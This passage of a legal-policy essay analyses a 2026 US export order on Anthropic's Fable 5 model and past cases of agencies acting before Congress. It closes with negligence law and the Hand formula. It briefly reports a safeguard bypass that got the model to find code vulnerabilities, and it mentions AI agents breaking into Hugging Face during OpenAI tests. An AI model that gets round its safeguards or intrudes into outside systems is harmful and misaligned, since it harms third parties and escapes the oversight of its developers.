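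However, a judge might not have applied the ordinary test. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency procedure and court review, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company challenging an export restriction must instead show that officials plainly exceeded their powers and violated a clear, mandatory limit. The Supreme Court later compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass". A judge could therefore agree with the critics' reading and still let the order stand.

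Other statutes would not have worked better for the government. The Treasury can restrict cloud services to sanctioned countries under the 1977 emergency-powers act, but the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers.

### A dispute about evidence

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when it refused. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports administration officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked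 the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. A source close to Anthropic said instead that officials demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes without presenting any details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. It essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair statutory process based on technical facts. It warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

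Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had revealed something special, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 kept very little from foreign spies.

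The government has a reasonable answer. Officials were presumably worried about what else the bypass might unlock, since Fable 5 is the Mythos model with safeguards. A harmless result from one bypass doesn't prove that the safeguards work. But this answer needs evidence that the bypass worked on more dangerous requests, and the government has not published any. No independent party has checked all of Anthropic's account either, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

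### Who reviewed the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, but would not say whether there had been one (S&P Global, 2026). He said officials had evaluated the risk. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

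Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, since skipping the other departments makes sense when a shipment of chips is about to leave port. It is harder to say whether the interim-controls power required more process. The 2018 statute allows those controls for technologies the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. Nobody had put Fable 5 through that process before the letter arrived.

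Four members of the House, two from each party, had raised this point in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who disagree about preemption, both signed it. The letter's twelve questions included whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had judged all the models by one standard, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. A published rule would normally have answered most of these questions in advance.

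The silence about the June order was worse because some people suspected the order was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. These facts don't prove retaliation, and officials had a specific security complaint. But when an order is secret and applies to only one company, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the motive is retaliation or security.

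### The withdrawal

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, he withdrew the controls on both models. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him citing a new evaluation of the risks they "now presented".

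In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

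Supporters of the order can fairly credit it with a quick repair and closer cooperation. But the repair dealt with a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing new. If the source close to the company is right that Anthropic never refused a fix, officials might have got the same repair without an order. The wider promises are probably more valuable, but they came out of a private negotiation after officials had switched off Anthropic's best products, so they are weak evidence of what the law required.

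### What no court has decided

Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Anthropic never joined the suit. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes Legion's complaint that the ground it was losing to competitors "cannot be regained after the fact". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once the government withdrew the order.

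No court has decided whether a hosted model is controlled "technology", or whether letting a foreigner use it is an export. It is unclear whether the department can impose interim controls without first going through the public process, or use a regulation about particular countries to restrict people from everywhere else. We also don't know whether the major questions doctrine applies to such an order, or how closely a judge would examine the security evidence.

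The Pentagon dispute suggests that courts could decide the last question either way. A California federal judge rejected the security rationale and found unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals panel in Washington accepted that rationale (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those rulings concern military purchasing, but they involve the same company and much the same argument about deference.

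A later case may settle some of this. The bureau's November rule on overseas data centres also treats remote access as subject to export law, and unlike the June order, it is still in force. But it covers the use of chips, so a court could uphold it without deciding anything about models. The same rule removed the export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If officials want to restrict another model quickly, they will probably have to send another letter, and the company that receives it may again prefer a deal to a lawsuit.

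### Reporting, voluntary testing and investigation

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a more limited use of executive power than the June order. Companies would have had to report every quarter on AI training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and on very large computing clusters, as well as on how they protected model weights and what their safety tests had found. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. Lawyers could have disputed whether a power to survey industry covers continuous monitoring of a commercial product, but the rule would only have required companies to disclose information, and they could have kept releasing models as before.

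No court had to resolve that argument either. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule. The bureau had published a draft and collected comments, which is much closer to the process Freeman and Spence had in mind than a private letter, but this process was so slow that an election came before the rule was final.

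Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, asked agencies to set up voluntary testing. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. An executive order cannot by itself impose duties on private companies, but because the programme is voluntary, it needs no new power over them. Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case.

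The June 12 letter put pressure on developers to take part in nominally voluntary reviews. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed away. By then, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. A developer that cooperates because it fears an export order is obeying an unwritten requirement, so it has nothing to challenge in court. The public can see even less, because officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, days after the executive order, to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*).

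The Federal Trade Commission has a firmer legal basis for acting and, so far, has required less. On September 30 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand documents and testimony, and a 1914 statute, broadened in 1938, lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer promised a safeguard and didn't use it, the commission could bring a fairly conventional deception case. An unfairness case would be harder, because the commission would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Catastrophic risk from a model that has not yet hurt anyone fits that test poorly.

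An investigation alone doesn't impose a safety requirement, so the commission has not yet acted ahead of legislators or the industry. It would do so by ending the case with an order that required, for example, outside testing before each release. Companies often accept such orders to avoid a trial, and competitors' lawyers read them closely. A settlement with one developer could therefore shape practice across the industry without a judge ruling on whether the commission has the power to require such testing.

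## Four agencies that moved before legislators agreed

It will take years to see how the June 2026 export order and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation turn out, but we can already see how older cases ended. American agencies acted on gene splicing in 1976, tobacco in 1996, financial derivatives in 1998 and broadband in 2015 without waiting for Congress to agree. For each, it helps to know what people already agreed on, what power the agency claimed, what it did, who later reversed or ratified it, and what happened afterwards.

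Strictly speaking, only the tobacco and broadband regulators acted first. The derivatives regulator merely asked questions, and the agency that dealt with gene splicing wrote down precautions that many of the scientists involved had already accepted.

### The FDA and tobacco

By the mid-1990s Congress had accepted that smoking was dangerous and that shops should not sell cigarettes to minors. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, which put warnings on packets, banned cigarette adverts from television and radio, and required states to ban sales to minors in order to receive certain federal grants. But it had never given an agency general power to regulate tobacco. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the safety of medicines and medical devices, had told legislators for decades that it could regulate tobacco only if a seller made medical claims.

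In 1995 the FDA changed its position on cigarettes. Its statute covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the agency had obtained evidence that manufacturers designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine. It therefore concluded that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The agency published a proposal, received more than 700,000 comments and issued a final rule in August 1996. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18, made shops check the identification of customers under 27, restricted vending machines and limited most print adverts to plain black text. Because 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before they were 18, the agency reasoned that if fewer teenagers started smoking, fewer adults would eventually die from it.

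Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. The district court accepted that the FDA could regulate tobacco but rejected the advertising limits, and let only the ban on sales to minors take effect during the appeal. The FDA then spent about $34 million a year on contracts with states to inspect shops, according to *Rebuffing Clinton, Justices Limit FDA On Tobacco*, a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project. In March 2000 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency had no power to regulate tobacco. The FDA immediately began shutting down the inspections.

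In the majority opinion, which LSU Law's *Reading a case closely* reproduces with a teacher's questions, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded that the FDA's statute could not apply to cigarettes. The statute lets a drug or device stay on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, and the FDA had itself found that cigarettes were unsafe. If the statute applied, the agency would have to ban them, yet Congress had passed six laws on the assumption that people would go on buying them. O'Connor added that Congress would hardly have delegated such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion". This argument was an early version of the major questions doctrine.

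The FDA had anticipated the dilemma. It had argued that a ban would be worse for public health because more than 40 million addicted smokers would overwhelm the health system or turn to a black market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*. This was sensible policy, but the majority replied that the statute required the FDA to judge whether a product is safe for the person using it, rather than whether the public would be worse off without it.

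O'Connor also said that the Court was relying on the laws Congress had passed, not the bills it had rejected. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that Congress had rejected bills to deny the FDA authority over tobacco as well as bills to grant it, so the failed bills proved only that neither side had the votes. This part of the case is mildly encouraging for an agency that wants to regulate frontier AI, because Congress has debated many AI bills but has not built a separate body of AI safety law that an agency's rule could contradict. The encouragement is limited, though, because the Court gave failed bills more weight in its 2022 climate decision.

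Breyer responded to the complaint that unelected officials were making the decision by arguing that voters elect the president and would notice a rule this conspicuous. The FDA issued the rule ten weeks before the 1996 election, which President Clinton won. But voters had many other issues to consider, so his victory is weak evidence of what they thought of the rule.

Congress eventually sided with the FDA. In the 2003–04 Congress, the Senate attached a tobacco bill to a tax package, but House negotiators took it out. The bill became law in June 2009 and required the FDA to reissue the 1996 rule with a short list of changes and without repeating the rulemaking. The FDA's *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (2010) quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's remark that it made "no sense to require FDA to reinvent the wheel". The reissued rule took effect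 in June 2010, almost 14 years after the original.

Congress ratified the rule but not the legal theory behind it. The FDA had lost in court under a test of safety for the user, and Congress replaced that with a test of what protects the health of the population as a whole. *Section 102 of the Tobacco Control Act* also forbids the agency to cite its 1995 and 1996 legal arguments as binding precedent. The rule still had to satisfy the Constitution. The FDA left out its original ban on billboards near schools because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar state ban on free-speech grounds in 2001, and an appeals court struck down the limit on print adverts in 2012.

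Nearly 4,000 Americans aged 12 to 17 took up smoking every day in 2008, according to the FDA. The Supreme Court can't be blamed for all of them, because teenagers already had some of the protection that the FDA had wanted to give them. Every state had restricted sales to minors by then, and inspectors that year found violations at only 9.9% of shops, the lowest rate in the 12 years of the federal programme. The tobacco companies had also accepted some limits on marketing in 1998, when they settled lawsuits brought by the states. Nobody knows how many more teenagers the full rule would have kept from smoking during the delay.

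An agency that acts first can also provoke a law that leaves it with less power than before, as an earlier tobacco case shows. In January 1964, a week after the Surgeon General reported that smoking contributed to deaths from cancer and other diseases, the Federal Trade Commission proposed compulsory warnings. Its final rule would have required every packet and advert to say that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress asked the commission to hold off, and in 1965 passed a statute with milder wording. Packets had to say that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", adverts needed no warning, and no agency could demand anything stronger on the packet. Congress doesn't always weaken what an agency proposes. When the broadcasting regulator proposed a ban on cigarette commercials in 1969, Congress enacted one itself. But opponents of federal preemption in AI have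 some reason to worry that a bold move by an agency would lead Congress to pass a weak statute that blocks stronger ones.

### The CFTC and derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". The private market had grown to about $80 trillion by the end of 1998, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). That figure is notional, meaning it counts the sums traders use to calculate their payments. Those sums are far larger than the payments themselves.

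There was no agreement on whether anyone regulated this market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had exclusive power over futures, which are standardised contracts to buy or sell something later. Even government economists were unsure whether a privately negotiated contract counted as one, as Williams (1999) told a colleague at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*.

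On May 7, 1998, the CFTC, under its chairwoman Brooksley Born, took the mild first step of issuing a concept release, a document that asks for public comment before an agency has proposed anything. Born said that changes in the market required the commission to review its regulations (CFTC, 1998). The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* stated that the release "in no way alters the current status of any instrument or transaction".

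Other financial regulators objected the same day. They doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction and feared that its questions would make existing contracts less secure. That fear had a legal basis. Futures traded off an exchange were generally illegal, so a court that classed a private derivative as a future might refuse to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* describes this as a risk that market participants often raised. A bank that had lost heavily on a contract would have had a strong incentive to argue that it was an illegal future. Regulators and the industry also said that supervision could drive the business to unregulated places overseas, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

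The Treasury drafted a bill to stop the commission from acting, and in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born urged senators to consider it very carefully. In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had made enormous bets with derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. Congress still put a six-month moratorium on CFTC action into a spending bill in October, saying it wanted to give a group of senior regulators more time to study the market, as POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts. Comments on the release were still coming in, and the Securities Industry Association's letter, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), is dated October 13.

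One of the two legislators who had requested the study later told a U.S. Senate hearing that the CFTC had seemed ready to regulate these contracts unilaterally, and that he had wanted to build "a broad consensus on the Government's role". In November 1999 the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the CFTC unanimously recommended that Congress exempt most private derivatives between large institutions. Born had left the CFTC by then. Two weeks later the agency withdrew the release, and in 2000 Congress passed a statute that broadly followed the recommendation.

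The consensus did not last. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had used private derivatives to guarantee other firms against losses on mortgage-linked securities. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then gave the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission power over most of the market. The act required traders to report their deals and to put many of them through clearing houses, which collect collateral from both sides.

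The record doesn't show that Born would have prevented the crisis if Congress had not intervened. The CFTC had not proposed a rule, so nobody knows what one would have required, whether it would have survived a lawsuit, or whether it would have covered the contracts that AIG sold years later. Even with a rule, lenders could have made reckless mortgage loans.

The case does undermine one argument for waiting, that agreement among the responsible officials is a sign they are right. Four senior regulators studied the question for a year and agreed, but Congress reversed much of the resulting policy a decade later. The case also shows how a short pause can become permanent. The moratorium lasted six months, but by the end of their study the regulators wanted to exempt the market altogether. People considering a three-year freeze on state AI laws might reasonably ask whether it would also become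 permanent.

### The FCC and net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband company should carry all lawful internet traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing particular websites. Democrats generally wanted binding rules and Republicans didn't, and Congress passed no statute either way. The outcome depended on how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classified broadband. The Communications Act lets the commission regulate a "telecommunications service" much like a telephone company, but gives it far less power over an "information service".

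The FCC repeatedly changed its position on net neutrality. It adopted rules in 2015 under President Obama on the basis that broadband was a telecommunications service, repealed them in 2018 under President Trump, and moved to restore them in 2024 under President Biden, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2015 rules and later upheld most of the repeal. It could do both because judges still deferred to agencies at that time and both readings of the law were reasonable.

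*Loper Bright* ended that arrangement in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon put the restored rules on hold, and on January 2, 2025, it struck them down. All three judges agreed that broadband companies offer only an information service. They wrote that the new approach "means we can end the FCC's vacillations", as quoted in Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*. Law Dork's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down Net Neutrality Rule* says the commission's changes of position were key to the ruling. As Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* noted, the judges did not address the major questions doctrine, since they thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough.

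A decade of federal effort produced about three years of binding rules for broadband companies. State laws have filled some of the gap. Cambridge's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* cites California's net neutrality act of 2018, which still applies.

The ruling also makes it riskier for an agency to test a doubtful power. Before 2024, an agency whose policy was dropped after an election could expect a later administration to restore it. Now a court's reading of the statute binds future administrations too. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband service unless Congress acts. The FDA suffered a similar loss in 2000, when its ambitious rule led to it losing even the power to police sales to children, which hardly anyone opposed. An agency that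 stretched an old statute to license frontier models could likewise lose more modest powers that it might have used quietly for years.

### The NIH and recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, so they voluntarily stopped certain experiments. In February 1975 leading scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could safely resume. They drew up principles for matching the precautions to the risk of each experiment.

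The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's academic biology, turned those principles into guidelines. The NIH had no general power over laboratories, but they could attach conditions to their grants. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money and temporarily barred them from deliberately releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA. The director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them on June 23, 1976, before his staff had finished the environmental impact statement. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he thought letting the research proceed was most urgent.

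That motive helps explain why scientists cooperated. They had stopped some of their own experiments and could use the guidelines to start again. The FDA was asking cigarette companies to sell fewer cigarettes, which is much harder to get people to accept.

The scientists' agreement did not extend to the public. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a total ban on the research, which would have stopped it at both Harvard and MIT (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The following March, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences. Members of Congress introduced about 16 bills over a few years, but none passed, although most observers at first thought that one was bound to.

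The guidelines spread anyway. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that the other federal agencies supporting such research had adopted them and that most industries had decided to comply voluntarily. The first major revision was slow and bitter, and ended in December 1978. After that, the NIH revised the guidelines roughly every three months and relaxed them as the feared dangers failed to appear.

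This case is the most attractive of the four for anyone who wants a regulator to move early on AI. The agency acted quickly and kept adjusting, and neither the courts nor Congress overruled it. But it had two advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It could threaten to withhold grants, while frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers. Scientists had also agreed on specific precautions before the government wrote anything down, but today's leading developers disagree even about whether a model that fails a safety test should stay off the market.

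Luck also played some part. If a spliced microbe had escaped in 1977 and made people ill, historians might now describe the same guidelines as lax rules that scientists wrote for themselves.

### OSHA and the ready-made standards

An agency can avoid much of this conflict by adopting standards that an industry has already agreed on. Congress tried this in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. For two years from April 28, 1971, the Labor Secretary was to turn existing national consensus standards into binding rules, unless a standard would do nothing for workers' safety or health. These standards came from voluntary bodies in which companies took part. *Kiewit Power Constructors* (2018), decided by OSHRC, the commission that hears challenges to workplace safety citations, confirms that the Secretary did not have to give notice or invite comments. According to FindLaw, Congress wanted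 rules as rapidly as possible and wanted industries to be generally familiar with them already.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) acted after both the legislature and the industry. It published a large body of binding standards about a month after the statute took effect, faster than the FDA, which had 700,000 comments to handle.

Many of the provisions OSHA had adopted did little for safety, and in 1978 it revoked several hundred of them. Others became outdated, and in November 2004 the agency announced another effort to remove such material. ISHN's *OSHA Publishes Final Rule on Consensus Standards* lists sawmills, arc welding and temporary labour camps among the subjects whose rules still cited obsolete standards. A company can ignore a pointless detail in a voluntary standard, but once the government makes the standard law, an inspector can fine the company for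 ignoring it, and the agency usually needs a new rulemaking to remove the detail.

Skipping public comment also caused legal trouble later. In September 1971 the Secretary extended rules written for firms that supplied the federal government to every employer the new statute covered, again without public comment. According to OSHRC, one of these rules required facilities for quickly rinsing chemicals off the eyes and body. A construction company was still litigating over that rule in 2018.

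A regulator that made AI developers' current safety practices compulsory would run the same risks, probably sooner, because methods of testing models change much faster than methods of running a sawmill. It would also make the weakest practices compulsory along with the best. Industry consensus makes a rule easier to adopt, but somebody still has to check whether the rule is good.

### How the moves ended

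| Agency | What people already agreed on | Power it relied on | What it did | Who reversed or ratified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, tobacco | Smoking kills, and minors should not buy cigarettes | A 1938 statute on drugs and devices | Issued a binding rule in 1996 | The Supreme Court reversed it in 2000; Congress revived most of it in 2009 |
| CFTC, derivatives | Very little, including whether the law covered the market | Its disputed jurisdiction over futures | Asked for comments in 1998 | Congress imposed a moratorium and then exempted most of the market; Dodd-Frank changed course in 2010 |
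| FCC, net neutrality | Very little; the parties were opposed | A 1934 statute, as later amended | Adopted binding rules in 2015 and again in 2024 | The next administration repealed the first set; a court struck down the second |
| NIH, recombinant DNA | Scientists had agreed on principles at Asilomar | Conditions on research grants | Issued guidelines in 1976 | Nobody reversed them; other agencies and most industries adopted them |
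| OSHA, workplace safety | Industry bodies had written standards | A direct order from Congress | Made the standards binding in 1971 | OSHA itself spent decades removing bad or outdated provisions |

Whether an agency's move lasted depended less on how forceful it was than on whether anyone powerful wanted to stop it. The CFTC only asked a question about derivatives and lost almost all its authority over them, while the NIH imposed detailed conditions and kept them. Banks and other regulators opposed the CFTC, and tobacco companies and broadband providers fought the agencies in their cases, but most molecular biologists wanted the NIH to succeed. If this pattern holds, a rule requiring AI developers to report incidents, as several states already do, is much more likely to survive than one that blocks a profitable release.

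The tobacco case also suggests that an agency's work can still be useful after it loses in court. Congress could reissue the FDA's rule in 2009 because the agency had published its evidence, answered its critics and written the text. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on AI reporting gave legislators something similar to build on, but the department's private letter to Anthropic gave them almost nothing because the government never published its evidence.

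Ratification can take a long time, however. Congress took 13 years to revive the FDA's rule and 12 to give the CFTC power over most of the market that Born had asked about. Cigarettes changed little between 1996 and 2009, but frontier models will change a great deal in 13 years, so a statute that came that late would probably ratify an answer to a problem developers had long since moved past.

These cases don't show how often acting early succeeds. People remember Born's derivatives release because a financial crisis followed, and the tobacco case because the Supreme Court made new law in it. Agencies have presumably also written many sensible rules under old statutes that nobody challenged, and have often held back when the danger turned out to be imaginary. Historians rarely study either kind of episode, but a fair count would have to include both. Even then, nobody could know whether Congress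 would have passed its tobacco law sooner, later or never if the FDA had waited in the 1990s.

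## Courts and industry custom

A court can hear a negligence claim without a statute that covers the product involved, whereas an agency needs one to regulate tobacco or broadband. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. Judges developed negligence law case by case, mostly without legislation. According to Lawfare, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. That duty applied to frontier AI developers before any legislature had considered them.

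A plaintiff who wins a negligence case normally gets money rather than an injunction, but the judgment still pressures other companies to take the precaution the defendant failed to take. Courts look at industry custom, meaning what firms in the industry ordinarily do, to decide how much care is reasonable, but they can still find that the whole industry is careless.

### The tugs without radios

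In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey after the tugs rescued the crews.

Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia the same afternoon and sheltered at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had heard radio weather reports. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington, Virginia, twice a day. The morning forecast for March 8 mentioned increasing winds, and the evening one predicted that they would become "fresh to strong". The crews of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither. The radios on both tugs, including a home-made one on the *Montrose*, belonged to the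 masters rather than the tug company, and neither worked properly.

The owners of the coal and the barges blamed the tug company, but no statute required its tugs to carry a radio. The federal radio law covered only ships carrying at least 50 people, and it required those ships to have a transmitter to call for help, not a receiver to hear forecasts.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found that the masters had navigated reasonably given what they knew. The case therefore depended on whether their employer should have supplied working radios. Coxe held that it should have, because nearly every tug on the coast used one. His main evidence came from one of the tug company's own witnesses, the master of a tug that had sheltered, who said that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios.

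On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand upheld the result but rejected that reasoning. He saw "no custom at all", since only one company supplied its tugs with radios. He accepted that what most people do is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts "must in the end say what is required". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it warned masters of dangers they could not otherwise learn about.

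Coxe measured custom by counting the radios on board, whoever owned them, while Hand counted the companies that supplied and maintained them. The same disagreement could easily come up with AI. If engineers at most developers tested models for some danger on their own initiative but only one company required the test, lawyers could argue either way about whether testing was customary.

Hand's best-known remark is that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". But he didn't need to go that far, because some tugs already had radios. A court could at least say, he wrote, that those tugs were right "and the others too slack". *The T.J. Hooper* is therefore strong authority for requiring a precaution that some firms already take, but weaker authority for one that nobody takes. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI install outside evaluators,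 as they have promised, and a rival refuses. If the rival's model then causes harm that evaluators would probably have prevented, the rival will be in roughly the tug company's position.

### The case for leaving custom alone

Richard Epstein has long defended custom against judges who want to overrule it. *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) traces the history of custom in accident law. His core argument, given in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* (2008), is that a real custom comes out of repeated voluntary dealings between the people it affects, so it is evidence of what benefits all of them. On this reasoning, the tug case looks like a poor place for a judge to interfere, because the tug owners, barge owners and coal merchants were all businesses that could bargain over equipment and price. If radios were worth the money, the merchants could have paid a little more for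 tugs that had them.

A coal merchant in New York could hardly check whether a radio in Virginia worked, which weakens this argument. The argument is least convincing when a device is new, because customs take time to form.

Epstein also accepts a limit on custom, which he thinks should not bind outsiders who had no part in forming it and systematically lose from it. A bank that buys access to a model can negotiate over its safeguards, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its cybersecurity tests. So even a strong defender of custom has little reason to let AI developers' shared habits determine what they owe outsiders.

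Other scholars object to relying on custom because it can penalise firms that try something better. *Torts and Innovation* argues that judging firms by customary practice in effect taxes innovators and subsidises those who copy conventional technology. A developer that replaced a standard safety test with a better one could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. Solomon suggests a compromise in which courts presume that statutes, customs and market practice reflect reasonable care. An injured person could probably still rebut that presumption with good enough evidence.

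### Proving what AI developers do

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds that industry standards are already emerging for risk analysis, third-party auditing and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. A plaintiff would still have to prove what each developer does, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes their practices as often highly opaque. A tug captain could tell the court what equipment other tugs carried, but someone suing an AI company may need a court order to see its internal documents, and may learn little about its competitors. The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish should help, though the prospect of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

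*Operational Agency* (2026) applies Hand's reasoning to developers' records. It argues that developers have a duty to act on available safety logs and risk assessments, just as tug owners had a duty to listen to forecasts. This claim may be easier to win than the one about radios. After the June 27 alert, about two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the tests. A plaintiff could argue that the company ignored the warning. OpenAI could reply that the early activity looked much less serious than what followed, and a court would have to judge the decision by what the staff knew in June.

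A written standard would not settle such cases. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions on technologies from railways to digital platforms and found that following a standard almost never decided a case in the defendant's favour, and that breaking one was rarely enough for the defendant to lose. They expect courts to be especially cautious about AI standards, because committees are writing them before engineers have settled on good practice or learned much from accidents. Their sample is fairly small, and they disclose that ChatGPT helped them research and draft the article, but their finding is what one would expect from Hand's opinion. A developer that hires an auditor under the White House accord will have useful evidence of care but could still be held liable.

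### The Hand formula

Hand said more about how to decide what is reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. The employee responsible for looking after it had been ashore for 21 hours, and someone on board could have called for help in time to save it. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

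B < P × L

Strictly, P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability, since few precautions remove a risk entirely.

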